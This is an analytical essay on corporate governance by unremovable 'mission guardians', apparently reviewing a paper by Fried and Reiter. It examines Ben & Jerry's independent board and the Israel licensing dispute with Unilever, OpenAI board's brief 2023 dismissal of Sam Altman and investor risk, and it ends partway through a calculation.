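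Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's present guardians will soon repeat what their predecessors did. OpenAI presumably chose them partly because it expected them to behave differently. Slowing OpenAI down would also do less good now that competitors have caught up, and engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. But Fried and Reiter expect the risk to grow in the long run, as new guardians arrive and circumstances change. At Ben & Jerry's, the board and Unilever kept their disputes private for about 20 years before the conflict over Israel. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that anyone designing such a structure must "imagine successors who are not as congenial".

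Fried and Reiter acknowledge that a kill switch makes guardians less likely to do too much and more likely to do too little. They expect that investors would leave the guardians alone if humanity were really in danger, partly for fear of public criticism or government intervention. This expectation is less reassuring when people disagree about whether the danger is real, as they usually will before anything has gone wrong.

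The same board can do both too little and too much. *Amoral Drift* describes OpenAI's board in 2023 as giving in to employees and Microsoft, while Fried and Reiter describe it as overreaching. Both accounts fit, because the directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but not enough practical power to make the dismissal last. Most of them lost their seats to people from senior positions in government and technology. Doing too much may therefore have made the next board more likely to do too little. The reverse could also happen if a board lets problems build up for years and then tries to fix them with a single drastic decision.

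### Do the premises hold?

The trade press has mostly repeated the argument without challenging it. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (2026), for example, used it to advise companies to define clearly who has authority over what. But several of the argument's premises can be disputed.

The first is that the mission conflicts sharply with profit. Fried and Reiter say that pursuing OpenAI's mission faithfully will almost inevitably mean sacrificing profit. But a dangerous product can hurt the company that sells it, through lawsuits, lost customers or stricter regulation, and then guardians and investors may want the same thing. They are most likely to clash when the harm would fall on outsiders, or when they disagree about how likely the harm is.

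Ben & Jerry's fits this premise awkwardly. Fried and Reiter count it among the companies whose missions everyone understood from the start to conflict sharply with investors' interests. Yet they argue that the 2021 decision fell outside the company's historical mission, which concerned matters such as sustainability, charitable giving and opposition to a growth hormone for cows. On their account, the guardians caused trouble by acting outside that mission, and a board with a much milder mission could do the same.

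Fried and Reiter exclude Hershey and Novo Nordisk from the comparison. Both are listed companies controlled by bodies whose members choose their own successors, but those bodies depend on the companies' profits to pay for a school or for medical research. Hershey's trustees would breach their duty if they appointed directors who put other goals ahead of profit. This distinguishes the two companies from OpenAI, but sharing investors' financial interests does not guarantee that nonprofit control will run smoothly. Eldar and Ørberg (2025), in *Response*, described it as "under stress" at both OpenAI and Novo Nordisk.

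The second premise is that guardians can override investors. At Ben & Jerry's they could do so only on certain matters, because Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. OpenAI's nonprofit board had much broader formal authority. In both cases the guardians could start a dispute but lacked the power to win it. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, therefore draws nearly the opposite lesson from Ben & Jerry's, arguing that the structure left the company's mission exposed to an unchecked parent and that this also disappointed investors who wanted both profit and activism. More powerful guardians might have stopped Unilever from giving the licensee permanent rights, but they might also have cost Unilever's shareholders even more.

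As for the third premise, investors have sometimes forced guardians out without a clear right to do so. When Unilever spun off its ice-cream business in 2025, the new parent company imposed term limits that disqualified three of Ben & Jerry's independent directors, including the chair. Fried and Reiter reply that the former directors are challenging their disqualification in court, and that for more than four years everyone involved had acted as though the parent could not remove them. At OpenAI, pressure from investors and employees forced out most of the directors in less than a week. This kind of informal accountability takes effect only once a crisis has begun.

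Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened if the directors had been answerable to investors. Their doubt seems plausible for Ben & Jerry's, since Unilever could have replaced the board. It is less clear for OpenAI. Its directors said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. An ordinary board might also dismiss a chief executive for that, though it would probably talk to its largest investors first.

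The fourth premise, that nobody can reward guardians for serving the mission, is the hardest to dispute. *Amoral Drift* considers a related idea, giving executives and employees more shares if the company meets safety goals, usually over three years. But safety is hard to measure, so whoever measures it has great influence over everyone's pay. Some of the worst harms might also appear long after the three years end. Paying guardians for results would raise the same problems. Still, many people, such as judges, do careful work without performance pay. The premise shows that pay won't correct guardians who go wrong, but it doesn't show that they will go wrong.

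### Only three companies

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that fit their definition: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mission bodies also control Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, but those companies have no outside investors to override. Of the three that qualify, only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI have had fully insulated guardians, and both had a public crisis.

A record of two failures out of two is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each company had only a 30 percent chance of such a crisis, both would have one 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). It helps to count years as well. Ben & Jerry's went about 21 years under this arrangement before its crisis, and OpenAI's for-profit business went almost five. That makes two crises in roughly 26 company-years:

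2 ÷ 26 ≈ 0.077 a year, or about one every 13 years.

Anthropic created its Trust in 2023 and has not had a comparable crisis. If it had faced the same constant annual risk for three and a half years, its chance of avoiding one would have been

e^(−0.077 × 3.5) ≈ 0.76.

So even if the kill switch had no effect, Anthropic would have had about a three in four chance of avoiding a crisis so far. The chance may be higher, since the Trust did not at first have the right to elect a majority of the board. Fried and Reiter admit that they don't know why Anthropic has avoided a crisis, but they are confident that the kill switch makes one much less likely. That confidence has to rest on their reasoning about incentives, since the record is too short to support it.

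Fried and Reiter also drew the idea of Ben & Jerry's risk from these same two cases, so the cases can't serve as an independent test of it. The cases also differ greatly. One involved an ice-cream maker with a single shareholder and a board with limited powers, and the other involved an AI company whose board controlled everything.

Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. He discloses this on the first page but doesn't name the dispute or the side that engaged him. This is a good reason to compare the paper's account of events with other sources, though it doesn't undermine the logic of the argument.

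Fried and Reiter acknowledge that guardians might work well at some companies for decades or even indefinitely, and that they don't know whether society is better off with fully insulated guardians at OpenAI. They mainly warn investors not to ignore what happened at the only two companies that have tried them. The warning holds despite the small sample, because an investor doesn't need to know the exact odds of a crisis to want compensation for the risk.

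They also predict that few future companies will choose fully insulated guardians. In a shorter version of the argument, Fried and Reiter add that companies that do install guardians will probably include a kill switch. Gioino writes that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who left senior roles at OpenAI to start their own AI companies, installed no guardians. This fits the prediction, although founders may simply prefer to keep control.

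### Investors who knew what they were buying

One reply is that nobody forced these investors to buy. OpenAI warned everyone who invested in its for-profit business before 2025, in writing, that they could lose all their money and would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation". It also told them that its mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. Unilever agreed to Ben & Jerry's independent board in order to buy the company. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that Anthropic told buyers in its prospectus about the founders' votes and the Trust's power over the board.

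Investors who know about a risk can pay less for their shares. If a share would pay $10 a year forever and investors want a 10 percent return, they would pay $10 ÷ 0.10 = $100. If they also see a 2 percent chance each year that the guardians will permanently halve the company's payments, they expect to lose about 1 percent a year. They would then need a return of roughly 11 percent before counting that loss, and would pay $10 ÷ 0.11, or about $91. The founders bear the cost of the guardians by raising about $9 less per share. If they value the mission enough to accept this, and investors are satisfied with the price, no one seems to have grounds for complaint.

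The price would also have to reflect the arrangement's everyday drawbacks. Fried told Gioino that needing the agreement of a trust or its directors can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business, even without a crisis.

Fried and Reiter could accept most of this. They don't accuse the companies of deceiving anyone, and they advise investors to take the risk into account. But consent has limits. Shareholders can normally lose no more than they paid, while Unilever, according to Fried and Reiter, lost far more in market value than Ben & Jerry's was worth. Unilever also published disappointing results around that time, so the guardians may have caused only part of the fall. Also, most of Unilever's shareholders in 2021 had no say in a deal it made in 2000.

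Investors also need to know the terms. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post from October 2026, shortly before Anthropic's listing, found nothing in the company's charter that would let other shareholders override the Trust. It inferred that any such rule must be in the Trust's own agreement, which was not public. Outsiders can't accurately price the power to override the Trust if they don't know how many votes it takes. Even with complete documents, investors can't know who the guardians will be in 20 years.

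The idea that founders accept a lower price because they value the arrangement doesn't fit OpenAI very well either. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and when it later wanted to loosen the nonprofit's control over the business, state attorneys general insisted that the nonprofit stay in control. Fried told Gioino that the result was the best OpenAI could do under its constraints.

### The opposite of the mission

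If guardians who sacrifice profit for the mission are doing their job, the case against them depends on showing that they also damaged the mission. Fried and Reiter judge this by what the guardians themselves wanted, so they can avoid arguing about whether a boycott was justified or whether Altman deserved to be fired. But they still have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

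At Ben & Jerry's, the Israeli licensee had been selling the ice cream since the late 1980s and would presumably have continued if the directors had done nothing. Unilever's settlement meant he no longer needed the company's consent to renew his license, so the directors lost the chance to stop the sales later. This was a real setback, but "the opposite of their mission" is a strong description of it, since the sales were already happening. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors either misunderstood the limits of their power or cared more about taking a stand, which they did, than about succeeding.

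The comparison is harder at OpenAI. Fried and Reiter think the failed dismissal may well have made the company less safe, because some of its most safety-minded researchers eventually left, as did most of the guardians. But critics who expect mission boards to do too little would say that commercial pressure was going to weaken this board anyway. If they are right, the directors may have lost only influence they were already losing, and their drastic attempt to use it was less reckless than it looks. And because OpenAI's mission was to benefit humanity, researchers who continue their safety work at another company are not necessarily a loss to that mission.

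Fried and Reiter concede that the directors may have had other motives. OpenAI's board might simply have disliked Altman, and Ben & Jerry's directors might have been pursuing their personal politics. They reply that double trouble followed in both cases, whatever the motives were. This is a good answer for investors, who lose the same amount either way, but a weaker one for the mission. If the directors were not really pursuing the mission, their failure is poor evidence that directors who do pursue it will set it back. It would instead support an older and simpler worry that people nobody can remove may use their power for their own ends.

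## Ben &amp; Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield started Ben & Jerry's in Burlington, Vermont, in 1978. By 1999 its stock had fallen almost 50 percent from its peak, and larger companies wanted to buy it. Unilever, the consumer-goods group that makes Dove soap and Hellmann's mayonnaise, bought it in 2000 for about $326 million. To close the deal, Unilever agreed to let people it could not dismiss overrule it on parts of the business.

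### The bargain of 2000

Fried and Reiter reconstruct the arrangement from the merger agreement, the company's charter and a shareholders' agreement. Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats, one with the chief executive. The other nine went to "Class I" directors, who chose one another and their successors by majority vote. Only a majority of the Class I directors could have one of them removed. Unilever owned every share but had no vote on these nine seats.

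The board had far fewer powers than an ordinary one. Ben & Jerry's became a close corporation, and Vermont law allows the shareholders of such a company to shrink the board's powers or do without a board entirely. Unilever kept every power that the documents did not expressly give to the directors:

| Matter | Who was responsible |
|---|---|
| Social mission | The board had "primary responsibility", working with the chief executive |
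| Brand | The board could block the chief executive from licensing or using the trademark in ways that a majority reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity |
| Charity | The board divided the company's annual donations between the Ben & Jerry's Foundation and other causes |
| Choice of chief executive | Unilever, after consulting one or two directors |
| Finance, operations and everything else | Unilever, through the chief executive |

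The documents listed eleven social priorities, such as sustainability, support for nonprofits and opposition to genetically modified ingredients. The company's objectives could change as long as they stayed consistent with its historical mission, described in the charter as "progressive" and "nonpartisan". Unilever promised not to prevent the board from meeting its obligations.

If Unilever thought the directors were abusing their position, it would have had trouble proving a breach of duty. Vermont law requires directors to do what they reasonably believe is in the corporation's best interests. Unlike Delaware law, it does not require them to put shareholders first.

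But the directors couldn't control the company's money or staff. Everyone at Ben & Jerry's, including the people who ran its website, answered to a chief executive Unilever had appointed.

### Two decades behind closed doors

In the years before the conflict over Israel, the board released flavors that celebrated Barack Obama's presidency and called for action on climate change. These flavors probably cost Unilever little and may have helped the brand.

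The most expensive known disagreement came in 2008, when the chief executive proposed closing the company's plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The board says it objected that the closure would devastate the local economy and betray the social mission, and that Unilever agreed to keep the plant open. This account may favor the board, because it comes from a complaint the board filed against Unilever 14 years later. If it is accurate, the directors won on what looks like an operational matter, even though the acquisition agreement gave Unilever control of operations. Unilever may have given way because it valued good relations with the directors more than the savings from closing one plant.

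Fried and Reiter cite a history of the company that describes frequent tension with Unilever, though the relationship looked calmer from outside. At times the directors considered suing Unilever for breaching the agreement.

### The Israeli license

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream under license since the late 1980s. His territory included places beyond Israel's 1967 borders, such as the Jewish Quarter of Jerusalem's Old City. Around 2014 activists began pressing the board to end sales in these areas. Anuradha Mittal, who became chair in 2018, took a growing interest in the issue.

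In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to distribution in Israeli settlements. Three months later the company and Zinger changed the license to cover only "the State of Israel". Zinger kept selling in the settlements, and he apparently had little choice, because Israeli law forbids businesses to discriminate between customers by location. A company that wanted to leave the settlements might therefore have to leave Israel.

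On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's told Zinger that it would not renew his license when it expired at the end of 2022, and announced the decision on its website. The board had made the decision, but against its wishes the chief executive added a sentence to the announcement saying that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board sent its own statement to NBC, accusing Unilever and the chief executive of violating "the spirit and the letter of the acquisition agreement".

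The State Department and a group of senators quickly criticized the boycott. Customers in Israel filed two class actions, and Israel's competition authority, which had approved the 2000 merger with conditions, opened an investigation. More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and several ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. In 2022 Zinger sued Unilever and Ben & Jerry's in the United States.

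Unilever settled with Zinger in June 2022 by transferring the Israeli business to him, so he no longer needed a license that the board could refuse to renew. He received the rights to the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones, but not the rights to the English ones.

### What the boycott cost Unilever's investors

Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value within a very short period. They base this on a fall of up to 6 percent in the share price of a company worth about $150 billion:

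0.06 × $150 billion = $9 billion.

The headline of the news report cited for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices, not the boycott. Those prices had worsened the outlook for Unilever's profit margins, and Unilever had published disappointing results on July 22, three days after the license announcement. The $9 billion figure therefore covers the whole drop, which had at least one obvious cause besides the boycott.

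Gioino gives larger figures. Unilever's stock fell 8 percent in the first week and more than a fifth over six months, and its market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the months after the announcement. These figures are hard to reconcile, since a fifth of a $150 billion market value is $30 billion, and Gioino does not explain how much of the fall was due to the boycott.

A longer period makes the problem worse because it includes more unrelated news. In January 2022, just before the six months ended, investors learned that Unilever had offered £50 billion for the consumer-health business of GSK, a British drugmaker. Many hated the idea, and the shares fell sharply.

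The same failed bid also makes it harder to attribute the departure of Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, to the boycott. Fried and Reiter note that Jope announced his retirement during the dispute, after the activist investor Nelson Peltz had advised him to end the boycott and then joined Unilever's board. But the headline of the report they cite mentions the "GSK debacle" and Peltz's arrival, and does not mention ice cream. Peltz's fund buys into companies it considers underperforming, and another critic, the fund manager Terry Smith, complained about Unilever's attention to social issues in general.

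Economists usually try to separate one piece of news from the rest with an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market and then look for the part of its movement that the market doesn't explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share usually responds to the market, and α is its average return when the market is flat. Suppose α is zero and β is 0.5. If the share falls 3 percent on a day when the market falls 2 percent, its expected return is −1 percent and its abnormal return is −2 percent. For a company worth $150 billion, that abnormal return would be a loss of $3 billion.

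The adjustment would matter here because fears about COVID-19 drove down stock markets around the world on the day of the license announcement. The cleanest window would run from July 19 to July 21, after the announcement and before the results. It would measure only investors' initial expectations, not any damage from later lawsuits and divestments.

Neither Fried and Reiter nor Gioino reports such a study, so their figures do not show how much of the loss the boycott caused. It could have caused a large part of the early fall or almost none of it. Fried and Reiter's comparison, that Unilever lost far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth, could hold even if the boycott caused only part of the $9 billion loss. If the brand was worth $2 billion, for example, the boycott would have to explain more than 22 percent of the drop. That is possible, but Fried and Reiter have not shown that the boycott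 had an effect that large.

Gioino puts the divestments from Unilever at almost $1 billion across seven states but names only six (Florida, Texas, New York, New Jersey, Arizona and Illinois). Fried and Reiter's list includes Colorado, which may be the seventh. New York's main state pension fund held $111 million of Unilever's stock. In total the states sold less than 1 percent of the company. Unilever loses no cash when a pension fund sells its shares to another investor, so sales on this scale probably embarrassed the company politically more than they hurt it financially. But in March 2025, almost three years after the transfer to Zinger, Unilever told a court that it or Ben & Jerry's was still on the boycott lists of at least nine states.

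Unilever also had to pay lawyers in at least two countries, and it made concessions to the board, described below. A group of its shareholders sued, claiming it had misled them about the risk of a boycott, but a court dismissed the case because the shareholders had not shown that Unilever intended to deceive.

The brand seems to have done well. Brady (2026), in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*, reports revenue of more than $1 billion across 40 markets and 9 percent growth so far in 2026. The dispute clearly harmed Unilever, but the size of the harm is unknown. There is little sign that customers stopped buying the ice cream for long.

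### Did Unilever break the agreement?

The board sued Unilever in July 2022, though Unilever's two representatives on the board objected. The board argued that Unilever had no right to transfer the Israeli business, because the agreement made the directors responsible for safeguarding the brand.

The directors could cite the documents' provisions on their power over trademark licensing and Unilever's promise not to obstruct them, while Unilever could cite those on its authority over finance and operations. The trademark clause allowed the board to stop actions "by the CEO", but the parent had made the deal with Zinger.

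Fried and Reiter argue that the boycott fell outside the company's historical mission and that a position on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict is hardly nonpartisan. They also found a 2000 license agreement in which Ben & Jerry's promised to make reasonable efforts to get Unilever the right to do business in Israel.

These are serious points, but the charter's mission statement is broader than Fried and Reiter's summary of it. The statement, which they quote in a footnote, commits the company to "eliminate injustices in our local, national and international communities", and its next sentence says that the focus is on children and families, the environment and family farms. A director relying on the first sentence and Unilever relying on the second could honestly disagree about whether the mission permitted the boycott.

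A judge refused to block the transfer while the case went on, and in December 2022 the two sides settled. No court decided whether Unilever had broken the agreement by selling the Israeli business.

The settlement gave the board some money to direct but did not reverse the transfer. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose. Under a later amendment it would also spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or on direct help for the farmers who grow them. That makes at least

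2 × $2.5 million + 10 × $2 million = $25 million,

some of which would buy almonds that Unilever could use. Fried and Reiter call this extracting funds for "favored recipients". The directors could reply that Unilever agreed to the price to end a lawsuit it might have lost.

### The parent's control of the money

Unilever could veto Mittal's choice of charities if it had a reasonable objection, and it did so in 2023. An arbitrator upheld the veto the following March. Mittal proposed two other groups, Unilever refused again, and in November 2024 the board filed a second lawsuit.

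This suit covered much more than the donations. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) lists the main allegations, some of which the board added later. The board said Unilever had censored statements about Gaza and President Trump, failed to make promised payments and forced out a chief executive who supported the company's activism. It also accused Unilever of threatening to dismantle the board and sue its members personally. Unilever denied the censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

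In April 2025 Unilever threatened to stop funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year from the company, unless the foundation agreed to a quick audit. Fried and Reiter date the cutoff to June, while the foundation's announcement, in Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026), dates the decision to April.

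*Ben & Jerry's Foundation says it will shut down amid legal dispute* (Alfred, 2026) reports that the audit found conflicts of interest and weak financial controls. The foundation disputes this and says earlier audits raised no similar concerns, according to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation may suspend operations after funding cut* (2026). If the auditors are right, Unilever had a good reason to withhold the money, whatever it thought of the boycott. But the timing, five months after the lawsuit, makes it easy to see why the foundation suspects retaliation.

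In July 2026 the foundation had to leave its offices, and it plans to suspend operations at the end of the year unless it wins in court. About $600,000 of its annual grants go to organizations in Vermont. Magnum, which by then owned Ben & Jerry's, said it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). Six weeks later Ben & Jerry's signaled that it intended to replace the foundation.

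The merger documents gave the board control over how to divide the company's donations but guaranteed the donations for only ten years. From 2010 on, at least under those clauses, the foundation depended on Unilever's willingness to keep paying.

### The spin-off and the new board

Unilever announced in March 2024 that it would spin off its ice-cream brands, and in December 2025 they became the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which Reuters says was worth about €7.8 billion. Fried and Reiter suggest that Unilever may have done this partly to get away from the Ben & Jerry's directors. That is possible, but Unilever also gave up Magnum, Wall's and Breyers, which had caused it no such trouble, and it presented the separation as part of a wider plan to improve growth.

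Magnum warned investors before it listed that the governance of Ben & Jerry's "may pose certain risks" to its reputation and operations. It moved against the board at once by changing the bylaws' eligibility rules for directors. A new nine-year limit counted years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of business integrity. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, leaving only the parent's two appointees on the board.

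Magnum has since accused Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct as chair, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights.

The former directors asked the court to consider the bylaw changes as part of their 2024 lawsuit. On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, and replaced Unilever with Magnum as the main defendant. He held that the merger agreement did not give the independent directors or the foundation standing to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own right for the missed payments.

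Without that standing, many of the directors' powers are hard to enforce. Under the merger agreement, Ben & Jerry's could get an injunction if Unilever broke its promises. But the company that Ben & Jerry's would have to sue owns it and appoints its chief executive.

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) describes their experience in fields such as civil rights, environmental justice and free speech, so Magnum has not simply appointed industry executives. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the company had added them improperly. A company spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement. The new directors' independence will be tested when they want to say something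 Magnum opposes.

### The board's power or the parent's

Fried and Reiter argue that the arrangement was flawed because the directors could not be removed. The directors' complaints suggest instead that the parent company had too much power over a board it had promised to leave alone.

The immunity did cost Unilever something, since it spent more than four years in conflict with directors it could not simply replace.

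Yet Unilever prevailed on the issue that started the fight, because the directors' protection covered little beyond their seats. An investor who cannot replace a board can still defeat it by controlling what the board needs in order to act. The directors could refuse to renew a license, so Unilever sold the business that needed it. Unilever also objected to the charities the directors had the power to choose, and later stopped paying the foundation.

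van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, compared the protections in the 2000 deal and concluded that the independent board's composition had been "surprisingly resilient", much more so than Unilever's contractual promises. In this view the decisive mistake was selling the company at all, since founders who give up ownership have little leverage when the new owner changes its mind. The article appeared some months before Magnum rewrote the bylaws. The composition of the board turned out to be vulnerable too, which weakens the praise for that particular safeguard but strengthens the warning about selling.

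If the court upholds the new eligibility rules, Unilever may have been able to disqualify the independent directors all along by changing the bylaws, which would have spared its investors the conflict with them.

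## OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

Unlike Ben & Jerry's independent directors, OpenAI's nonprofit board had legal control of the whole business, and investors had no vote on who sat on it. In November 2023 four of its directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Less than five days later they reinstated him, and three of the four gave up their seats.

Much of what is now known about those days comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought against the company. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case produced thousands of pages of messages and sworn testimony.

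### Investors without votes

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2019 its directors had realized that donations would not pay for their plans, so they moved the work into for-profit companies that could raise money from investors. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) traces how the nonprofit kept control. Employees and outside funds invested through a limited partnership, in which limited partners supply money and a general partner makes the decisions. The general partner was a small company owned by the nonprofit. It also managed the operating company beneath the partnership, in which Microsoft owned 49 percent.

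Besides warning investors that its mission came before profit, OpenAI told them that the general partner could put all the cash flow back into research without owing them anything. They could earn only a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything above that cap belonged to the nonprofit. The cap was generous. GeekWire, which went through more than 200 of the court documents, quotes a 2019 email in which Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, doubted that it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". By January 2023, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, Microsoft had a target return of $92 billion on investments of $13 billion:

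$92 billion ÷ $13 billion ≈ 7.1 times its money.

The cap would also grow by 20 percent a year from 2025. A cap that high would cost Microsoft money only if OpenAI became enormously profitable, but Microsoft's lack of a vote mattered from the start.

Microsoft had some contractual protection. Under the 2019 agreement, OpenAI needed the limited partners' approval for "Major Decisions", such as changing its structure, paying out money to partners, merging or dissolving. Microsoft had put in 85 percent of the partners' money, which gave it an effective veto. But the decisions GeekWire lists don't include choosing the chief executive, and Microsoft had no seat on the board. The board could also deny Microsoft access to later models by declaring that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

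Investors would have struggled to win a suit over the dismissal. Aprill and colleagues explain that the directors owed their fiduciary duties to the nonprofit and its charitable purposes. Fried and Reiter found no duty that kept the directors from harming investors. The investors had also signed agreements that put the mission first. Investors could have accused the board of carelessness, but the board owed its duty of care to the charity.

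OpenAI allowed only a minority of directors to have a financial interest in the business. In November 2023, three of the six directors worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. According to OpenAI (2023), the independent directors held no equity. Sutskever held a stake that was worth about $5 billion two years later.

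### From Friday to Tuesday

Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports Sutskever's testimony that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he wrote a 52-page document that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner then voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. On the evening of November 16, they told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, of the decision. They wanted her to be interim chief executive.

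On Friday, November 17, the directors fired Altman on a video call at noon. Murati had called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, with the news 10 to 15 minutes earlier. OpenAI immediately announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and gave no examples. The directors also took Brockman off the board but expected him to keep his job. He quit within hours, as did the head of research and several others. Microsoft said publicly that it remained committed to OpenAI.

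By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman and his colleagues. Microsoft, Thrive Capital, other investors and OpenAI's own executives also pressed the board to take Altman back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One director replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Fortune (2023) reported that, in a similar exchange, a lawyer told Toner she would breach her fiduciary duties unless she resigned at once.

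The lawyer had a point. The nonprofit's most valuable asset was its control of the business, so directors who carelessly let the business collapse might have breached their duty to the charity. But because that duty was to the charity, the argument did not help investors.

The directors looked for another way to keep OpenAI going and met with Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership. Microsoft could presumably have vetoed the deal, since mergers needed its approval.

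On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a cofounder of the livestreaming site Twitch. The board told employees that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". That night Nadella announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join Microsoft.

On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

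The two sides spent Tuesday bargaining over a new board. Altman texted possible names to Microsoft's executives. Nadella answered "No" to one of them, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, called one candidate a "strong strong no". Late that night OpenAI announced the terms. Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, would join him. The new board would have the dismissal investigated. Microsoft later received the right to send a nonvoting observer to board meetings.

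### What made the directors give way

By Sunday night the directors had heard from Microsoft, the funds, their own executives and at least one lawyer. The lobbying and legal warnings did not persuade them to reinstate Altman, and they hired Shear instead. Over the next 24 hours they came under new pressure, as Microsoft publicly offered jobs to OpenAI's staff and almost all of them threatened to accept.

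The job offer made the letter believable. Suppose an engineer would receive $5 million in shares by staying at OpenAI for the next few years. Without another offer, quitting in protest would cost that engineer $5 million, and the board could reasonably expect most people to stay. If a new employer makes up the difference, quitting costs nothing. Microsoft estimated that taking on OpenAI's staff, including matching their pay and the shares they had yet to earn, would cost about $25 billion:

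$25 billion ÷ 770 ≈ $32 million per employee.

This is an average, and founders and senior researchers would have received far more than most. Salesforce also offered to match OpenAI's pay, according to Fortune (2023).

Toner's testimony supports this explanation. She said that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" and made the employees' threat much more credible. Toner had an interest in presenting the retreat as a considered decision, but the timing fits her account, as does Sutskever's explanation for changing sides. Piedmont Exedra reports that he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI and called his vote to bring Altman back "a Hail Mary" to save the company.

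Employees also had a financial reason to prefer OpenAI under Altman to a new job. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor report in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that by Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected the sale to collapse or go through at a lower price. Aprill and colleagues remark that the letter might have meant more if its signers had not been hoping to profit from their shares.

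Some employees had little wish to work for Microsoft. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* cites insiders who said staff intended to look for jobs at other AI start-ups instead. This hardly weakened the threat, because they would have left OpenAI either way.

The employees' threat to move to Microsoft worked because the board members needed the company to pursue the nonprofit's mission. They held no shares, and one of them had said that destroying the company might serve that mission. But if the researchers had moved, they would have continued much the same work under a board that answered to Microsoft's shareholders, and the nonprofit would have controlled an almost empty company. Toner said that Microsoft's offer to hire the employees changed her view of how best to pursue the mission.

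### What investors risked and what they lost

Fried and Reiter write that the directors almost wiped out OpenAI's investors. This fairly describes the danger on Monday, when nine in ten employees were threatening to leave. If they had left, the investors would have owned part of a company that had models and customers but hardly anyone to run it.

Microsoft would have suffered less, because it had a license to OpenAI's technology and would have employed many of the people who built it. Nadella said in a deposition that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing" but was better than seeing them go to a competitor.

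A risk is not the same as a loss, however. Suppose that on Monday OpenAI had a one in four chance of collapsing, and that a collapse would have made it worthless. At the price in the planned share sale, the expected loss was

0.25 × $86 billion = $21.5 billion.

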